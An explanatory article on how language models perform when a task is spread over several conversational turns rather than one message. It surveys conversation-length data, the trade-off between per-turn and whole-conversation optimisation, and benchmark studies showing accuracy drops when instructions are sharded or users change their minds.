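# Single-turn and multi-turn quality in language models, and whether optimising later turns pays off

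## How a conversation differs from a single question

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude let a person exchange messages with such a model for as long as they like. One user message and the model's reply make a *turn*. A task that fits into one message is *single-turn*, and a task or conversation that runs over several turns is *multi-turn*. Much of the early testing of these models used single-turn tasks, but the same model often does worse when a user spreads a task over a conversation than when one message states it in full. Developers therefore have to decide whether to focus on improving each reply, the early or late turns, or the conversation as a whole.

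### What the model reads

The model stores nothing between turns. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes its programming interface as stateless by default, so an application sends the full conversation with each request and adds each new reply to it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes the same process to developers. At the third turn, the model receives the user's three messages and its own two replies, in order, as one long text. It then samples a continuation, which means drawing at random from the likely ones, so the same history can lead to different replies.

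Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of the field, write this as

$$h_t=(q_1,r_1,q_2,r_2,\dots,q_t), \qquad r_t\sim\pi(r_t\mid h_t)$$

Here each *q* is a user message, each *r* is a reply, and $h_t$ is the history plus the newest message. The model, π, assigns a probability to every possible reply.

$h_t$ contains the model's own words as well as the user's. Anthropic notes that earlier "assistant" messages need not have come from Claude, since a developer can write them. A wrong figure in the first reply is part of the input at the second turn, whoever wrote it. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are a partial exception, because OpenAI advises developers to pass that reasoning back along with the reply. A model can take in only so much text at once, so applications cut or summarise very long histories. Anthropic is testing an option that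 stores the transcript on its own servers, but the model still works from that transcript.

A reply affects later turns both by staying in the conversation history and by influencing what the user says next. For example, a user may answer a clarifying question with a missing requirement, or try a suggested fix for a program and report a new error message. In the survey's notation, the next user message depends on both $h_t$ and $r_t$.

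### How a later message leans on earlier ones

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a good restaurant in New York. The next message might add a detail ("I am vegan"), change one ("make that Brooklyn"), build on the reply ("book the second one"), or be unrelated, such as a question about tax. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), the source of the restaurant example, defines adding a detail, changing a detail and switching to a related task as separate operations because they require different things of a model. The diner was vegan all along, so the model only has to take in the new fact. Moving the search to Brooklyn makes an earlier fact false, but that fact stays in the history that the model rereads. "Book the second one" refers to the model's own list, so if the model invented that restaurant, it carries the error into the booking.

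Other researchers use different categories. *StructFlowBench* (2025), a test of instruction following, has six relations between turns, including recall of something from two or more turns back and a request to summarise what came before. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists five patterns, including an opening request so vague that the model needs to ask about it.

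In the best recent count, most follow-up messages build on earlier turns. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people for *ThoughtTrace* to chat with one of 20 models about tasks of their own choosing. After the opening requests, about 76% of user messages extended or deepened the task already under way, 17% were completely new requests, and only about 4% tried the same thing again. Participants had ten minutes for each task, which may have kept them on topic more than ordinary chatbot use would.

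The last message of a conversation is therefore a poor summary of what the user wants. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) describes a shopper who asks for a light laptop for travel, then adds a limit of $900 and good Linux support, and finally writes "Not that one. Which is better?" The budget still applies, but the final message does not mention it. Tannenbaum used lists of cue words to search real conversations for nine kinds of requirement, such as price, place and time. In 50% of 670 commercial conversations and 45% of 7,463 from a public research collection, the last message left out at least one kind of requirement mentioned earlier. In 18% and 19% respectively, it introduced a new one. These counts cover only users' wording, and Tannenbaum did not test whether the omissions changed any answers. Some later messages do make sense alone, although *Do LLMs Benefit From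 Their Own Words?* (2026) strictly excludes any message that contains even one pronoun referring to an earlier turn, or that is just "No".

### How long conversations run

Most chatbot conversations are short. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares several public collections, including WildChat (logs from a free ChatGPT service whose users agreed to share them), LMSYS-Chat-1M (conversations from websites where visitors try out many models) and the paper's own ShareChat dataset (conversations that users of five chatbots chose to publish). For programming, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands by themselves.

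| Collection | Counted by | Conversations | Mean turns | Median turns | Turns that are second or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Yan and colleagues | 3.2 million | 1.61 | 1 | 38% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Yan and colleagues | 1 million | 2.02 | 1 | 50% |
| ShareChat | Yan and colleagues | 143,000 | 4.62 | 2 | 78% |
| SWE-chat | Baumann and colleagues | 18,000 | about 13 | – | about 92% |

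The last column is calculated from the totals, since each conversation has exactly one first turn and all its other turns are later ones. The median LMSYS conversation ends after one reply, but half of all replies in the collection come at the second turn or later because a minority of conversations run long. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, counted only replies that a user answered, which excludes every one-turn conversation. By this count, American English conversations in WildChat average 3.3 answered replies, or a little over four user messages.

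None of these collections is a representative sample of all users. People probably choose their more substantial conversations to publish, which would raise the average length in ShareChat. Length also varies by product. Within ShareChat, Yan and colleagues found a mean of 5.28 turns on ChatGPT and 1.41 on Perplexity, a search-oriented service where 63% of requests are for information.

Newer figures show short chatbot conversations but longer agent sessions. Profound's *Commercial conversations in ChatGPT more than doubled in a year*, which uses the marketing company's own data, reports that the mean length of ChatGPT conversations fell over a year from around three turns to between 2.2 and 2.4, with 53 to 63% of conversations ending after one turn. Profound guesses that better models now settle in one answer what used to take several. *PersonaForge* (2026) covers 16,000 agent sessions,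 half of them from an internal assistant, and finds a median of 10 user turns. But an agent can also remove the later turns. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds in Claude's chat app or its sister product Cowork, while the median session that does so in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, contains one human prompt.

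### When a better reply makes a worse conversation

*Reply quality* is how well one reply scores by itself, given what came before it. *Conversation quality* is how well the whole exchange serves the user. Li and colleagues use the simplest version of conversation quality, which is the sum of a score for each turn. The score can measure correctness, safety, satisfaction or whatever else matters.

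The reply that rates highest on its own can lead to a worse conversation. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to plan a day in Lisbon for a family. The model could write a full itinerary, with the castle in the morning and the steep lanes of the old town after lunch, or it could ask whether anyone in the family has trouble walking. A rater who sees only this turn might give the itinerary 7 out of 10 and the question 3, since the question contains no plan. The user then mentions that one grandparent uses a wheelchair. If the model asked the question, it now writes a plan that suits the family, which rates 9. If it wrote the itinerary, it edits that plan, removing the castle but leaving in the steep lanes, and the result rates 2. The conversation that began with the question totals 12, compared with 9 for the one that began with the itinerary.

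If everybody in the family walks well, the itinerary comes out ahead instead. The next turn builds on it and adds another 9, for a total of 16 against 12 for asking the question. Asking therefore gives up some score on the first turn, and it raises the average total only if the guess behind the itinerary is wrong often enough.

One formula covers both outcomes. Write $u_k$ for the score of turn $k$, and compare a reply $b$ with a reply $a$ at turn $t$:

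$$\text{value of } b \text{ over } a=\underbrace{u_t(b)-u_t(a)}_{\text{immediate gain}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>t}u_k\,\Big|\,b\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>t}u_k\,\Big|\,a\Big]}_{\text{change in all later turns}}$$

The 𝔼 is an average over the ways the conversation could continue. Let $b$ be the itinerary and $a$ the question, and suppose the guess suits one family in four. The itinerary's immediate gain over the question is 7 − 3 = 4. The next turn is worth 3.75 on average after the itinerary and 9 after the question, a change of −5.25, so the itinerary is worse by 1.25 overall. If the guess suits four families in five, the itinerary is better by 2.6. The two replies break even when the guess suits three families in seven.

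Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, has standard names for these parts. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) apply them to chat in *Regressing the Relative Future*. The *state* is the conversation through the newest user message, and the *action* is the reply. The *Q-value* of a reply in a state is the expected total score from that turn to the end if the model gives that reply and then continues as it usually would. With one family in four, the itinerary has a Q-value of 10.75 and the question has a Q-value of 12. The formula above is the difference between two Q-values. Gao and colleagues score the finished conversation once instead of adding up turns, so their Q-value is the expected final score.

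The value of an early reply depends on how well the same model recovers later. If the model had thrown out the bad itinerary and written a new plan worth 8, instead of continuing in its usual way, guessing first would have been the better choice even for the family with the wheelchair.

Per-turn optimisation means choosing or training each reply to score best by itself, so it counts the immediate gain and ignores the rest of the formula. This does no harm at the last turn of a conversation, which is the only turn in a single-turn conversation. It also does little harm when the next message is unrelated to anything before it. It is risky in long conversations whose turns build on each other, most clearly in coding sessions. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues found that agents used only 8,601 of about two million tool calls to ask the user a question, while users corrected the agent, rejected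 its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns. The 45.7% figure is based on labels assigned by a language model, and nobody knows how many of the corrections a question would have prevented.

### Stand-ins for people

The later part of the formula is hard to measure. Li and colleagues separate tests on fixed transcripts from live conversations. MT-Bench, an early and influential test, has 80 two-turn dialogues with the second user message written in advance. It can show how a model handles a history, but the second user message stays the same whatever the model replies to the first. Measuring how a reply changes what the user says next requires a live conversation. Because the state is only text, a researcher can feed in the same history twice, continue the conversation to the end from two different replies, and compare the results. Some training methods do this. It takes far more conversations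 than people could hold or grade, so researchers use models in place of people.

Developers train a *reward model* on people's ratings to predict how highly people would rate a reply or a conversation. Its main weakness here is in assigning credit to individual replies. Gao and colleagues start from the premise that reward models score whole conversations accurately, but not single turns. Such a model can pick the better of two finished conversations without identifying which reply made the difference.

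A *user simulator* is a program, usually another language model, that plays the user. Simulated users do not write like people. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares 4,000 real customer-service conversations with 1,000 simulated ones. Real users wrote a median of 19 words and stayed for three turns, while simulated users wrote 111 words and stayed for six, with a limit of eight. This comparison covers one simulator in one business, but Jin and colleagues also cite two studies from 2026 that found existing simulators biased and unfaithful. In the Lisbon problem, a user who volunteers 111 words has probably mentioned the wheelchair already, so a simulated trial would probably make clarifying questions look less useful than they are.

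Tack and colleagues avoid much of this by scripting the user. In their basic set-up, each message contains only what is new or changed, after a stock opening such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". This lets them control exactly what information the model receives and when. However, the script does not react to the model's replies, so a reply can affect later turns only through its text in the history, not through what the user says next.

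A *model judge* is a language model that grades or compares replies. Li and colleagues report that model judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on MT-Bench. Yan and colleagues had a small model decide whether chatbots had met their users' aims, and it matched the verdict of human readers in 87% of cases. Those are decent figures for short exchanges, but long and branching conversations have no single right answer to check against. Tack and colleagues call the reliability of model judges on such conversations an open question, and Baumann and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from the labels that a model gave their own data. Where a task allows it, doing without a judge is safer. Tack and colleagues build each conversation backwards from a problem with a known answer or a set of software tests, so that the user's last message completes the problem and the original check still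 applies. The resulting score is reliable, but it covers only the final result, not the earlier replies.

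## One instruction split over several turns

To measure how splitting an instruction over several turns affects quality, a researcher has to keep the task the same and change only how the user delivers it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions from existing single-turn tests, cut each one into pieces, and had a simulated user give the model one piece per turn. Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. They published a revised version in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The models in it date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but other researchers have reused the design on newer systems.

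### One problem in three forms

One of the instructions is a primary-school maths problem. Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

In the condition called FULL, the model gets this problem in one message, in its original wording. For the other conditions, a language model split the text into separate facts, called *shards*, and rephrased each as something a person might type. Two of the researchers then checked and edited them. Jay's problem has five shards. The first asks how long Jay will take, and the others add that he is preparing for a fight with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

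In CONCAT, the model gets all five pieces as a bulleted list in one message, under an instruction to take every point into account. In SHARDED, it gets the opening question alone, replies, and then receives at most one further piece per turn. If the piece about melting comes last, a model that answers at the fourth turn can only work out three hours, because the melting hasn't been mentioned yet. It then has to abandon that answer at the fifth turn.

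CONCAT is a control. If the rephrasing had lost a fact or made the problem confusing, scores would drop in CONCAT as well, so a drop only in SHARDED comes from delivering the instruction over several turns.

In SHARDED, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It is given all the pieces and the conversation so far, picks the piece that fits best, and words it casually. If the model under test asks about Jay's speed, for example, the simulated user gives his speed. The model under test is not told that information will arrive in stages. After each reply, a separate call to GPT-4o-mini decides whether the reply contains a full answer, and if it does, the original test's checker marks it. The conversation stops once an answer is right or the pieces run out, and its score is that of the best answer along the way. Laban and colleagues ran each condition ten times for every model and instruction, with around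 100 instructions in each of six tasks. That came to more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

### How far the scores fell

The averages in this table are calculated from the scores that Laban and colleagues report for each model. The Summary average covers only 13 models because two could not process texts that long.

| Task | What the model writes | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | Drop from FULL to SHARDED |
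|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | a Python function | 72 | 66 | 51 | 30% |
| Database | a query in the database language SQL | 88 | 81 | 36 | 59% |
| Actions | commands to other software | 90 | 89 | 51 | 44% |
| Maths | a number | 87 | 86 | 60 | 31% |
| Data-to-text | a caption for a table | 36 | 36 | 24 | 32% |
| Summary | a summary of about 20 documents, with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 | 36% |

For Code, Database, Actions and Maths, the score is the percentage of runs with a right answer. The Captions score measures overlap with captions people wrote, and a model judge grades the summaries, so low scores are normal in those two tasks. Every model scored lower in SHARDED than in FULL on every task, except that Cohere's Command A scored 27.7 in FULL and 27.9 in SHARDED on Captions.

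The drops in the last column average about 39%, the headline figure. Laban and colleagues also describe the result as a 25-point fall, from 90 to 65, which is a drop of only 28%. They do not say which scores these round numbers average, but the numbers are close to the stronger models' scores on maths, where GPT-4.1 fell from 92 to 71 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 91 to 66. On Database, GPT-4.1 fell further, from 93 to 46, so the 39% figure describes the whole experiment better.

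CONCAT scores averaged 95% of FULL scores, so the rephrasing explains little of the loss. However, before the main experiment the researchers discarded any instruction on which CONCAT scored less than 80% of FULL in a trial. This was a fair way to make sure the pieces carried all the information, but the high average is partly a result of it, so the 95% is a poor guide to how well models cope with rewording in general.

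Strong models lost about the same share of their scores as weak ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64% of its FULL performance and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, kept 62%.

Splitting an instruction in two was also enough to cause most of the damage, although the worst runs got worse with further splitting. In a side experiment, the researchers tested 31 instructions, each split into one to eight pieces. GPT-4o scored 100 in its best runs and 81 in its worst when the instruction was whole, 87 and 38 when it was in two pieces, and 90 and 19 when it was in eight. All 31 instructions were long enough to split into eight pieces, so even half of one was quite complicated. Splitting a shorter request in two might do less harm.

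### Best runs and worst runs

Because a model samples its replies, ten runs of the same instruction give ten scores, $S_1,\dots,S_N$ with $N=10$. Laban and colleagues calculate three numbers from them:

$$P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i,\qquad A=\text{percentile}_{90}(S),\qquad U=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

$P$ is the average performance. $A$ is the *aptitude*, or how well the model does in its best runs. $U$ is the *unreliability*, or the gap between its best and worst runs. Each is then averaged over all instructions.

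An example adapted from the paper shows why the average alone is not enough. Suppose a model gets ten instructions with ten runs each, and in FULL it always solves nine of them and never solves the tenth. Then $P$ = 90, $A$ = 90 and $U$ = 0. In SHARDED, $P$ falls to 60. The model may have lost the ability to do three of the tasks, so that it always solves six instructions and never solves the other four, which gives $A$ = 60 and $U$ = 0. Or it may still be able to solve all nine, but unreliably, succeeding on each in only six or seven runs out of ten, which gives $A$ = 90 and $U$ = 90.

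The actual results were closer to the unreliable case. Averaged over the 15 models, aptitude fell from 76 to 65, or about 15%, while unreliability rose from 23.5 to 49.9, or 112%. Scores in the worst runs fell from about 53 to about 15. GPT-4.1's score fell from 82 to 71 in its best runs and from 68 to 24 in its worst.

These measures make the contrast look sharper than it is. With ten pass-or-fail runs, any instruction that the model solves between two and eight times has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If a model used to solve an instruction every time and now solves it eight times in ten, or only twice, its unreliability rises by the maximum amount and its aptitude does not fall. A small loss of aptitude means that the model still solves the instruction some of the time. For a person who holds the conversation once, the fall in the average score is the better guide.

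The definitions also explain why weak models seem to have become only slightly less reliable. Llama 3.1 8B's unreliability rose from 49 to 56, but the model was already erratic.

### Why a bad start persists

Laban and colleagues print in full one failed conversation between the simulated user and Llama 3.1 8B. The user asks for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. Over the next five messages, the user adds that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, and that a normal roll has 600 calories and a normal muffin 450. The right answer is 200 × 200 + 300 × 150 = 85,000.

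After an opening message with no details, the model invented four pastries, including a chocolate croissant and a hazelnut tiramisu strip, and estimated their calories. When the user later mentioned cinnamon rolls and muffins, it added them to this list as "Type E" and "Type F". After being told that the pastries were small, it also made the invented croissant smaller. It correctly calculated 40,000 calories for the rolls at the fifth turn and 45,000 for the muffins at the sixth, but gave 45,000 as its answer instead of the total the user had requested.

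The researchers propose four causes for failures like this one and support each with a pattern in their logs.

**Answering too early.** In Code and Maths, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. The other four tasks can't be compared this way because models mostly tried to answer from the first turn. Only the best attempt counts, so an early wrong answer does not directly lower the score. Either it makes later attempts worse, or the conversations differ in some other way. They may well differ, because the comparison mixes easy and hard instructions, and hard ones might be more likely to prompt a premature guess.

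**Building on old answers.** In Code, Database and Summary, the model's first attempt was about as long as its answers in FULL, but each later attempt was longer. Across the four tasks where the researchers measured length, final attempts were 20 to 300% longer than single-turn answers. Even correct programs were longer in SHARDED, averaging 850 characters compared with 668 in FULL. Laban and colleagues take this as a sign that models patch their previous answer and leave the old assumptions in, as Llama did with the croissant.

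**Neglecting the middle turns.** In Summary, the user supplies two documents per turn and the model has to cite its sources, so the citations show which turns it draws on. In summaries from the eighth turn, 20% of citations pointed to documents from that turn, 13% to documents from the first, and 8% each to documents from the second and third. An even split would give each turn 12.5%. The effect was weaker in better models. It is also the hardest of the four effects to generalise to other tasks, since overlooking two documents out of sixteen is not much like overlooking one line of a short maths problem.

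**Writing long replies.** This comparison is tighter because the researchers ranked the ten runs of each instruction on each model by average reply length, which keeps the task and model the same. Across all tasks, the fifth of runs with the shortest replies averaged 40.7 and the fifth with the longest averaged 35.6. In Database the scores were 43.8 and 31.3, but in Actions the runs with the shortest replies did worst. The researchers' explanation is that longer replies may contain more assumptions that mislead the model later, but a model that has already gone wrong may also write more.

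### What helped, and how much

Those patterns are all observational, so they cannot establish causes. The attempted remedies are more informative.

Two of the 15 models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, write out their reasoning before they reply. They kept 64% and 61% of their FULL performance, compared with 61% for the average model. Their replies were about a third longer than those of the other models, which may have cancelled any benefit from reasoning.

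Reducing randomness helped much less in conversations than in single messages. The *temperature* setting controls this randomness, and at 0 a model should always choose the most likely next word. In a trial with 40 instructions and 20 runs of each, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability in FULL from 17.8 to 2.8. In SHARDED, with both GPT-4o and the simulated user at 0, unreliability was still 29.7. Even at 0, small rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two almost equally likely words a model chooses, and in a conversation one different word early on can change everything after it.

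Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o beforehand that the user might not supply everything at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average score over four tasks rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. It gained nearly 7 points in Code but lost 6 in Actions.

Repeating the user's information did more. In SNOWBALL, the user restates all the earlier pieces along with each new one. In RECAP, the conversation runs as in SHARDED, and then one extra message informs the model that its answers so far were wrong, lists every piece and asks it to try again. These are the average scores on Code, Database, Actions and Maths:

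| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

RECAP closes roughly half of the gap between SHARDED and FULL, while SNOWBALL closes 31% for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. Only SNOWBALL is practical for an application, because RECAP requires knowing which message is last.

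RECAP is still the most informative result in the paper. Its final message contains everything in the CONCAT message but follows several turns of failed attempts, whereas the CONCAT message is the whole conversation. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in RECAP than in CONCAT, and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower, even though both had already had several tries. Facts that were missing or given only in a middle turn can't explain the drop, because the final message contains every fact. Something earlier in the conversation must be lowering the scores, and the models' own wrong answers are the obvious candidate.

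If a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues suggest that users ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. This manually converts a SHARDED conversation into a CONCAT prompt.

### How close the set-up is to real use

The simulated user's instructions describe someone lazy and in a hurry, who gives minimal information, never asks a question and never reveals more than one piece at a time. If a model asks for Jay's speed, his target and the melting rate in one reply, it gets only one of the three, whereas most people would probably give all of them. A model therefore gains little in this experiment by asking good questions, which may partly explain the weak effect of the hint.

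In other ways the simulated user is easier than a real one. It never contradicts itself or loses patience, and it always supplies every necessary fact by the end. The researchers also read a sample of conversations and found that about 98% had no simulation errors that affected the outcome. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse. That seems likely for users who are confused about what they want, but less likely for users who answer questions fully.

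People do write incomplete requests. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants restated a complete instruction to a chatbot in their own words and included every detail only 34% of the time. But a sharded conversation only adds facts, and Tack and colleagues identify other ways a request can develop.

The scoring favours SHARDED. A model given five pieces can make up to five attempts, and the best one counts, whereas FULL and CONCAT allow only one. A lucky guess at the second turn gets full marks and ends the conversation before the model can replace it with a wrong answer. A real user often can't tell which of five answers is right. If only the final reply counted, the drop would be larger than 39%.

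All six tasks are in English and have solutions that a program or a model judge can check. The experiment doesn't test creative writing or open-ended advice. In a seventh task, the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a German text to translate, two sentences per turn, and found no drop in scores. GPT-4o scored slightly higher in SHARDED than in FULL, at 40.9 against 35.9. A new pair of sentences leaves the earlier translation intact, whereas learning that Jay's snowballs melt changes the whole answer. Laban and colleagues conclude that models get lost when each new piece of the instruction forces them to redo the solution.

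### Newer models, and models that look things up

When the ICLR award committee considered the paper in spring 2026, the age of its models was a concern. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) judged in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* that the conclusions still applied to current models, and the paper received one of two top awards.

By then Laban's team had repeated the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10 to 20% on the Python task. Provenance Brief (2026), which summarised the article on 28 February, names GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 among the newer models. The comparison is loose because these figures come from a short news item, not a paper. The Decoder also describes the baseline as the single combined prompt,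 CONCAT, whereas the 39% is relative to FULL. Relative to CONCAT, the 2025 drop was about 36%, so the improvement would be only three percentage points.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (Handa and Azad, September 2026) gives much fuller data on a different kind of task, *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search program finds passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's input before it replies. Handa and Azad split 750 questions over several turns. Each question requires several facts, such as who wrote the novel behind a Stanley Kubrick film sampled on a certain album. Ten models answered the questions with each of seven search methods and from memory, in 1.5 million simulated conversations.

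Letting models look things up did not remove the gap between FULL and SHARDED. On a scale of 0 to 100 that measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, models without documents averaged 23.0 in FULL and 19.0 in SHARDED, a drop of 4.0 points (17%). With documents, they scored far higher in both conditions, but the drop was still 5.1 points (11.7%) when the search program used all the user's messages so far, and 7.1 points (16.3%) when it used only the latest. The drop with documents was therefore slightly larger in points but smaller as a percentage.

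The loss had a partly different cause, though. Averaged over the seven search methods, with all the user's messages as the search query, CONCAT scored 5.8 points below FULL, and SHARDED scored 0.6 points above CONCAT. The rewording, which made little difference in Laban and colleagues' experiments, therefore accounts for the whole average gap here. Some search methods depend heavily on exact wording. BM25, a classic method that matches keywords, lost 11.7 points to the rewording, then regained 5.2 in SHARDED because each new turn triggered another search. HippoRAG, which first uses a language model to pick out the names in a question, lost only 1.4 points to the rewording and another 3.4 to the splitting over turns.

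Better searching alone would not close the gap. Handa and Azad also compared pairs of conversations in which the search program found every necessary passage in both FULL and SHARDED, and the SHARDED answers still scored 11.6 points lower. The models had the evidence but failed to combine it when it arrived in stages.

RECAP worked much better in this study than in the original one, but only with some search methods. With HippoRAG and two others that extract names or keywords before searching, it recovered 92 to 123% of the gap, so the models did about as well as in FULL. With the other four, it recovered 7 to 39%. A restatement helps little if the search method cannot make good use of its wording.

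With documents, unreliability rose again, from 13.4 to 19.7, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. Without documents, the best and worst runs both fell by about 4 points and unreliability stayed the same. Splitting a question therefore doesn't always make results more erratic. When a model has to answer from memory, splitting the question seems to make its results slightly worse overall.

Strong single-turn performance did not prevent losses in this study either. GPT-5.6 Luna, the most recent OpenAI model in the group and the highest scorer overall, lost 18% without documents and an average of 5.4 points with them. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a mid-ranking model, lost only 0.7 points with documents, although its unreliability nearly doubled.

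## Users who change their minds during a task

A sharded conversation only adds facts, but people also correct themselves and move on to other tasks. In July 2026, Tack and colleagues published tests of nine models on conversations that include all these changes. GPT 5.5 solved 99% of a set of primary-school maths problems when each came in one message, but only 80.5% after the user had changed the request six times.

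### Building a conversation backwards

A changed request usually has a different answer, so Tack and colleagues start with a problem whose answer they know and work backwards. They use GPT 5.1 to separate what the problem asks for from its details, then to write earlier turns that could have led to that problem.

In the restaurant example, the original problem might be to book a table at a vegan place in Brooklyn. To *reveal* a detail, the script leaves it out at first, so the user asks for a restaurant and later adds "I am vegan". To *revise* a detail, the script starts with a wrong value, so the user first searches in all of New York and then changes the location to Brooklyn. To *switch* task, the script starts with a task that shares some details with the final one, so the user asks the model to find a restaurant before asking it to book one.

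The invented turns must not affect the answer to the original problem. To check this, the researchers have a model solve the final problem with and without the details that belong only to the earlier task, and they discard the conversation if the extra details make the answer wrong.

In the main test, each kind of change happens twice, so a conversation can have up to seven turns. Only the outcome of the last turn counts, whereas Laban and colleagues credited the best attempt at any turn.

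### Scores on four kinds of task

| Task | Problems | GPT 5.5, one message | GPT 5.5, six changes | Average, one message | Average, six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 200 | 99.0 | 80.5 | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| Database queries | 100 | 80 | 71 | 73.7 | 64.4 |
| Web search | 100 | 65 | 57 | 46.7 | 35.1 |
| Software | 50 | 86 | 80 | 82.7 | 74.0 |

The search questions identify a person, place or thing by several clues, and the software tasks are real bug reports. The averages cover all nine models, except in the software row, which excludes three models that scored 0 after six changes.

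Every model lost accuracy on maths, databases and search. Maths losses were similar across models, at 16 to 22 points, while database losses ranged from 3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 23 for DeepSeek V3.2. Several models lost little on software, and DeepSeek scored 76 in both conditions. The software test had only 50 problems, so GPT 5.5's six-point loss amounts to three problems and Gemini's two-point loss to one.

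The three models that scored zero were GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3, which had scored 72, 84 and 56 with one message. Each agent could make 100 tool calls per turn, and Tack and colleagues report that several, including GPT 5.1, ran out, so the zeros do not mean that these models wrote bad code in every case. Fewer than 4% of calls edited or ran code, and the rest searched and read files. The researchers doubled the limit for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 because these two reached it more readily, so the higher limit may partly explain DeepSeek's steady score.

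*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) reports less reassuring results on 75 harder programming tasks, adapted so that a simulated user begins with a vague request, inspects the agent's files and adds requirements one at a time over about seven messages. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved about half of the tasks from complete instructions, but only about a quarter with this user. By the end, their code addressed over 90% of the stated goals on average, but often still failed the tests. Programming mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the causes that a model judge assigned to failed runs. Another 12% were cases where the simulated user never mentioned a necessary requirement, so the agents were not to blame for the whole drop in performance.

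Difficulty may explain part of the contrast between the two sets of software results. Tack and colleagues tested its effect directly on the database queries, which come with optional hints containing expert knowledge. Withholding the hints lowered GPT 5.5's score by 3.6% when the question came in one message and by 9.0% when the user changed the request partway through. Changes of mind may therefore do more harm on difficult tasks, which are the ones people most want to delegate.

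A model's score on the first turn also poorly predicts how well it uses later ones. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 newer agents 72 bug-fixing tasks with a simulated developer who may be vague or wrong about the cause, and ran the software tests after every turn. Claude Fable 5.1 fixed the most bugs in one turn (31.9%), but GPT-6-Astra had fixed the most by the eighth (81.9%). The study did not compare these results with those from a complete one-message request, so it does not show how much the conversation itself reduced the number of bugs fixed.

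### Which change does the damage

Tack and colleagues also tested each kind of change alone, again twice per conversation. These are GPT 5.5's scores:

| Changes | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one message) | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Reveal details | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Revise details | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switch task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
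| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Revealing details and revising them each lowered maths scores by two or three percentage points, while switching task lowered them by 11.5. Switching also lowered scores the most on database tasks. The researchers attribute this to the model having to disregard more of what came before while keeping the details that still apply. On maths, models did worse when the user revealed or revised something between the switch and the final question than when the question came immediately after the switch.

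Web search was different, because revealing details gradually lowered the score by 19 points and switching lowered it by only three. A model that starts searching with one or two clues may settle on the wrong candidate before it receives the rest, but this is a guess, and chance may account for some of the 19 points. GPT 5.1 lost only four points in the same condition, and GPT 5.5 scored 11 points higher when the conversations contained revisions and switches as well.

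Extra turns alone did not lower GPT 5.1's score on the maths problems. It solved 87% in four-turn conversations with one change of each kind, and 87.5% when three turns were added in which the user only repeated something. When those three turns contained further changes instead, it solved 82%. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, ran a similar check on a mixture of seven test collections. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.04 when the user only confirmed the request in the added turns, and by 0.31 in equally long conversations with changes.

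Discussing a detail without changing it can still lower a model's score. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, added two user messages to each of 414 sharded conversations. When these messages only asked to clarify a detail, the average score of eight models fell by 4.4 points. When the user proposed a change and then accepted it, the score fell by 5.6 points, only about one point more. This fits Tack and colleagues' finding that revisions do little harm.

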